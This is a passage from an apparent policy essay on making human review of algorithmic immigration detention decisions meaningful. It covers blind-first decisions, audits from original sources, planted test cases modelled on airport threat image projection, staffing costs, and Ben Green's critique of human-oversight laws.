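Lawmakers also reduced what employees can find out. An earlier version would have let them get a copy of their own data from the last twelve months that the system had used, but the final law gives them a "meaningful, objective description". If the description includes the dates of the late arrivals, the cashier may remember that she was on holiday then, but she will have much less to contest if it only mentions "attendance records".

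The law has two stronger provisions that would suit detention. An employer may not use the system's output for a decision unless it can corroborate that output. In proceedings over a breach, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A detention law could combine these provisions with the abandoned duty to investigate independently. The officer would then have to confirm the missed appointments with a source outside the system, such as the reporting centre's paper attendance sheet, or leave them out of her decision. If the man challenged his detention, the authority would have to prove that she had done so.

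## Ways to give the reviewer an independent check

Even if a law required outside evidence, an agency would still need a way to get it to the detention officer and let her act on it. Several changes to her work could help, but they address different failures. If the agency chose the wrong one, the man with the namesake would stay in detention.

### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

One inexpensive change is to have the officer commit to a decision before she sees the recommendation. The screen shows her the underlying records without the rating, the summary or the draft reasons. She enters her decision and main reason, and the software locks both before showing the recommendation. She can then change her decision if she explains why, and the log keeps both decisions.

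Forming a judgement before seeing the machine's answer reduces that answer's influence on the reviewer, which the order-of-judgement experiments measured. The EDPS notes that some hospitals already encourage radiologists to work this way, and suggests it for non-urgent tasks.

Recording the officer's answer both before and after she sees the system's recommendation also helps an auditor. Suppose the system recommends detention in 1,000 cases. The officer first answers release in 150 of them, but switches to detention in 90 after seeing the recommendation. An ordinary override record would show only the other 60, whereas an auditor with both answers could start with the 90. Managers could use the same data to find officers who lean towards release, so the agency would have to keep first answers out of performance reviews.

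The main drawback is that original records take longer to read than a summary. This change also doesn't correct shared errors, because the officer would find the namesake's appointments in the original records too.

### Original records and the person

Reviewers need a source that the system has not processed, or they may repeat its errors. The file should therefore show who recorded each fact, when, and how the software matched it to this person. Checking every fact would take too long, but the software could list the facts whose removal would change its recommendation. For the detained man, these are the two missed appointments. The officer would have to confirm each one with the reporting centre or leave it out of her decision.

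She should also speak to him, through an interpreter if necessary. A call alone may not be enough, because she may not believe him. She can check what he says against the attendance sheet and use his account to work out what to look for on it.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from reviewers who already had other sources. Allegheny County's call workers resisted many wrong scores, and the EU units that check air passengers rejected at least five in six automated matches. Neither was a controlled test of access to original records. The remedy also costs more than most, because someone has to keep the originals, answer the officer's questions and pay for the interpreter. Some originals will also be wrong, for example when a clerk has ticked the wrong line.

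### A second reviewer who works alone

A second reviewer can catch what the first one overlooked. The EDPS distinguishes between checking a colleague's decision and assessing the case separately without knowing that decision. Separate assessment better protects against the second reviewer copying the first, but the agency needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending the case to a third person who investigates it.

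Suppose each officer catches 60 per cent of the errors visible in a file. If one officer's misses are unrelated to the other's, together they catch 84 per cent. In the earlier example, with 1,000 wrong recommendations and 800 shared errors, adding a second officer would reduce the remaining wrong detentions from 880 to 832. Giving a single officer sources that exposed half of the shared errors would reduce them to 640. A second officer would probably help less than this, because both are likely to miss the same difficult errors.

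Two officers in one agency also answer to the same managers. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests first.

### An advocate for release

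Nobody now has a reason to look for evidence in the detainee's favour, such as the hospital letter that the software never searched for. An advocate would have one, because her job would be to argue for release in every case. The agency would have to send her the file before the decision, let her search the same databases and give her time to speak to the detainee.

The support for using an advocate comes mainly from economic models of competing parties, and it is weak unless the advocate can investigate for herself. If she makes the same plea for everyone, officers will soon stop listening, so her value depends on the facts she finds.

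If advocates spend two hours on each of 9,000 detentions a month, the work takes 18,000 hours. Each advocate has 120 hours a month for casework after leave, training and meetings, so 150 advocates are needed. A government could limit the cost by providing them only for first reviews and long detentions. A court or legal aid body should pay them, because an advocate who depends on the detaining agency for her next contract has a reason to avoid winning too many cases against it.

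### Release when the review is late

Under release by default, an agency must free anyone whose review is late, so the agency suffers from a backlog rather than the detainee. Police in England and Wales already follow such a rule. They must generally release a suspect after 24 hours unless they charge the suspect, or a senior officer or court extends the detention.

Suppose officers finish only 9,000 of the month's 10,000 reviews, and one detention in ten is wrong. Release by default would free about 100 people who should not be in detention and about 900 whom the agency could properly have held. Some of the 900 may abscond or hurt someone. A government could reduce that risk by letting a judge grant one short extension. The prospect of default releases would also give the government a strong reason to hire enough officers.

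The deadline alone could lead managers to demand faster signatures, so an approval should count only if the officer has confirmed the decisive facts at their source.

### Logs that the agency cannot rewrite

An agency that holds the only record of its reviews can delete it, or keep only the parts that support its decisions. To prevent this, the system could send a copy of every entry to a court or an inspectorate as soon as it records the entry. The copy should include the file exactly as the reviewing officer saw it, any draft reasons, the documents she opened and the decisions she made. The detainee's lawyer could then request the copy from the court or inspectorate.

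Keeping copies of medical and immigration records with an outside body creates another place from which they can leak. The outside body could instead hold a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would let it prove tampering without holding the contents, but it could not restore a file the agency had deleted.

Storing a log outside the system protects it only after the system has written it. If the software records that the officer "viewed" a letter whenever the page containing it loads, the inspectorate's secure copy will be misleading too.

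### What airports learned from false guns

Airport security has long had a way to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them, usually 1 to 4 per cent. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, she checks the bag again without it.

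The false items help because people tend to miss things they seldom see. In laboratory searches, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half the searches, but 30 per cent when they appeared in one search in a hundred. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that newly trained screeners miss rare targets too. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better on a set of bags with many threats, and the improvement lasted into the next set, when threats were rare again.

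Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports a similar result in simulated video surveillance, where people missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25 per cent when threats were more frequent.

Airports also use the false items to score screeners, who may have to retrain if they miss too many. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores are reliable enough for this use, analysing about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport had also run 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more false items also tended to find more real ones. But screeners overall found only 79 per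 cent of the real items, less than their scores on the false ones suggested.

A score needs many tests before it says much about one person. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false items gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. When a score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By this formula, 0.8 takes about 170 items and 0.9 about 390. A test that is too easy needs more items. By the last six months of the data, screeners found so many of the false items that a reliability of 0.7 required 189.

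Bad test images can also make scores misleading, because a screener who learns to spot their flaws can score well without getting better at finding guns. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34 per cent had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

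### A fair version for detention files

A fair test of whether officers catch errors would plant them in an invented person's file, or in a closed case with the identifying details changed. An agency should never plant an error in a real detainee's file, because a distracted officer might miss it and keep him locked up. Officers should know that tests occur but not which files are tests, and should be told the answer right after deciding.

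Some test files should have no error, because a detention officer who objected to everything would get a perfect score on a test with only wrong recommendations. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms with their data. The tests should also include wrong recommendations to release.

The hardest part is testing for shared errors. A test that consists only of a file measures only how well the reviewer reads files, and she could find every planted contradiction and still miss the namesake. The testers would need a reporting centre with a paper sheet that disagrees with the file, and an actor to answer the telephone as the detainee. They would also have to stick to questions with a definite answer, such as whose appointments these are, because they couldn't score decisions about mercy as right or wrong.

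At 30 minutes a case, an officer with 120 hours a month for reviews decides 240 cases. If 3 per cent are tests, she sees about seven a month, so she would need fourteen months to complete 100 tests. At two hours a case, she would need more than four and a half years. Individual scores would therefore be a poor basis for discipline. An office that decides 10,000 cases a month would complete about 300 tests a month, enough to tell whether the office as a whole is missing a particular kind of error.

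The detaining agency should not run the tests alone, since it benefits from easy ones. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Congress's audit office, describes several kinds of test used at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens American air passengers. Its operations staff use local role players to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, and its inspection office sends separate "red teams" whose tests are based on current threat intelligence. The inspector general of its parent department also ran covert tests in 2015, after which the agency retrained almost all of its screeners.

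For detention, an outside inspectorate could write the tests and hold the answers, while a few technical staff at the agency add the tests to the queue without telling managers. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit how long people can oversee such systems, so that they do not grow too close to the institutions they check. This limit would also suit the inspectors who write the tests.

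### An audit from original sources

Tests with planted errors measure how reviewers handle errors that the testers thought of. To estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, an agency has to investigate real cases again. Auditors would draw a random sample of approved detentions and investigate each one without seeing the system's rating or the officer's decision. They would get the paper attendance sheets, call hospitals and employers, interview the detainees, and record whether a fact that mattered was wrong.

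The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If p is the expected error rate and m the margin, the number of cases needed for 95 per cent confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m².

With an expected error rate of 10 per cent, this gives:

| Margin of error | Cases to investigate |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 139 |
| 3 points | 385 |
| 2 points | 865 |
| 1 point | 3,458 |

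In the earlier example, officers rejected 120 of 10,000 recommendations to detain and approved 9,880. If auditors investigated 865 of the approved cases and found 77 wrong (8.9 per cent), the agency could estimate that officers missed about 880 errors across all the approvals, with a range of roughly 690 to 1,070. If all 120 rejections were right, the officers caught between 10 and 15 per cent of the system's errors. The agency could not have learned this from its override rate of 1.2 per cent. It should check the 120 rejections in the same way, because some may have been mistakes.

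The auditors also need a sample of people whom the system did not flag. If they looked only at detainees, they could find people who should be free but not dangerous people the system had missed, and the agency would reasonably call the audit one-sided. Errors may be rare in this group. If auditors investigate 300 people and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Investigating people who were not under suspicion intrudes on their privacy, so these checks should rely on existing records and voluntary interviews where possible.

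An overall figure can be accurate even when the figure for a small group is not. If only 40 of the 865 detainees speak a particular language, the margin of error for them is about nine points. To get a two-point margin for that group, the auditors would need to sample 865 of its members.

At four hours a case, investigating 865 cases takes 3,460 hours, or a year's work for between two and three people. The auditors may also miss errors, so the true rate could be higher than their estimate. But unlike most audits, this one could help some of the people in its sample immediately, because many of the 77 would still be in detention.

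### How many officers the work takes

All of these remedies take staff time, and agencies often buy the system to save staff time. Suppose that before the system, an officer needed 60 minutes to gather the facts and decide a case. An agency with 10,000 cases a month needed 84 officers, each available for 120 hours a month.

| Minutes per review | Hours a month | Officers needed | Change from 84 |
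|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 7 | 77 fewer |
| 30 | 5,000 | 42 | 42 fewer |
| 120 | 20,000 | 167 | 83 more |

The saving disappears when a review takes as long as the whole job used to take. If the software costs as much as ten officers, the longest a review can take without losing the saving falls from 60 minutes to about 53. An agency therefore could not carry out careful two-hour reviews with a smaller workforce.

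The agency could try to reserve longer reviews for people who dispute a fact. If 2,000 people do so and get two hours each, and the other 8,000 get 30 minutes each, the agency needs 67 officers, still 17 fewer than before. But people can dispute a fact only if they know it is in the file, so the agency would first have to tell every detainee which facts counted against them. It could not safely let the system pick the 2,000, because nothing would lead it to pick the man with the namesake.

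Longer reviews can also save money by preventing wrong detentions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer costs £40 an hour and detention costs £120 a day. Two-hour reviews would cost about £767,000 a month more than five-minute ones. If they exposed half of the shared errors, they would prevent 240 wrong detentions in the earlier example. If each of those would have lasted 30 days, the government would save £864,000 in detention costs, not counting the harm to the people detained. A government that compares only salaries will therefore reject some reviews that would save more than they cost.

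### Ben Green's objection

Improving review procedures makes sense only if human review is worth repairing. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that governments should rely on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted only "solely" automated decisions, and the rest called for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight.

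He first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because people are bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and training and explanations do not reliably fix this. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

He then argues that a safeguard that fails is worse than none, because it makes a bad tool look acceptable. Officials who would not let a flawed algorithm detain people alone will approve it if an officer has to sign. Vendors and agency leaders can praise the tool's accuracy when they buy it and blame the officer when it goes wrong. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

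Green sees the same problem in rules that rely on frequent overrides. He says that if a tool needs many corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Even perfect reviewers would not address objections to a tool's purpose. They might make it harder to object, because the agency could point to its excellent oversight.

He proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. It would have to show that the tool does not belong in a category that should be banned outright, such as facial recognition by police, and that it suits the decision. Green sorts decisions by how much human discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

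| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans | Only humans |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans |

Where humans make the decisions but an algorithm might help, he would allow it only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. The agency would test how well people perform with the tool, first with members of the public and then with its own staff in a laboratory, and would keep monitoring performance after launch. None of the 41 policies required such a test before adoption. After testing, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

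Detention decisions need a lot of discretion, so under this scheme officers would make them even if the algorithm were excellent. The agency would have to prove that officers decide better with the tool than without it. For the detention officer, a convincing test would have to include errors like the namesake case.

### The case for fewer overrides

Much of Green's evidence also supports a different conclusion, that an agency might protect more people by restricting overrides and improving the system if people usually make things worse when they override it. Most American bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Green partly agrees, since he would leave some decisions mainly to a trustworthy algorithm and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

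Suppose a system is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases. Officers override it 500 times, and only 150 of those overrides are right. The officers have outside evidence for 120 of the right overrides but only 30 of the wrong ones.

| Policy | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers override as they see fit | 1,200 |
| Nobody overrides | 1,000 |
| Officers override only with outside evidence | 910 |
| Nobody overrides, but better record matching removes 300 errors | 700 |

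In this example, improving the system does more good than any rule about overrides, and it can correct a whole class of errors at once. Even a good reviewer finds these errors one at a time, but if the software had to match a reference number as well as a name, it would stop adding one person's appointments to the file of another person with the same name.

But a ban on overrides would be dangerous in detention, because an officer who learned that the appointments were not the man's would still have to confirm his detention. It would also rule out mercy, since a release for the sake of a sick daughter counts as an error if the only measure is whether people abscond. A better rule would require outside evidence for any decision harsher than the recommendation and leave officers free to be more lenient. At ICE, about 87 per cent of the early overrides made the outcome stricter, so this rule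 would have applied to most of them.

### What each side would have to show

Green's supporters would need to show that refusing a tool leaves people better off, since officers without one still make mistakes and some detain nearly everyone. His supporters would also need evidence that public approval stops bad tools, because a city council can approve a tool without understanding it. Many of the studies behind the claim that people can't oversee algorithms gave the reviewers little independent evidence. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study, in which staff corrected many errors, so he would have to show that reviewers with good evidence and real authority usually fail too.

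People who want fewer overrides would have to show that overrides in that agency add more errors than they remove, counting needless detentions and mistaken releases separately. They could not rely on the system's own records, because those records list an officer as wrong for rejecting the namesake's appointments. They would also have to show that the remaining errors do not fall mainly on one group, and that a detainee can still get a false fact removed quickly.

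One trial could test much of this. An agency would randomly assign cases to officers without the system, officers with the system and its file, or officers who also have original records and a call to the detainee. It could work out what would have happened if officers had always followed the system, without letting software alone detain anyone. Auditors would then investigate the cases from original sources without knowing which group each case came from.

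The trial would need about 1,350 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10 to 7 per cent. The 4,050 investigations would take 135 officer-months at four hours each. In the staffing example, five-minute reviews save that much work in less than two months.
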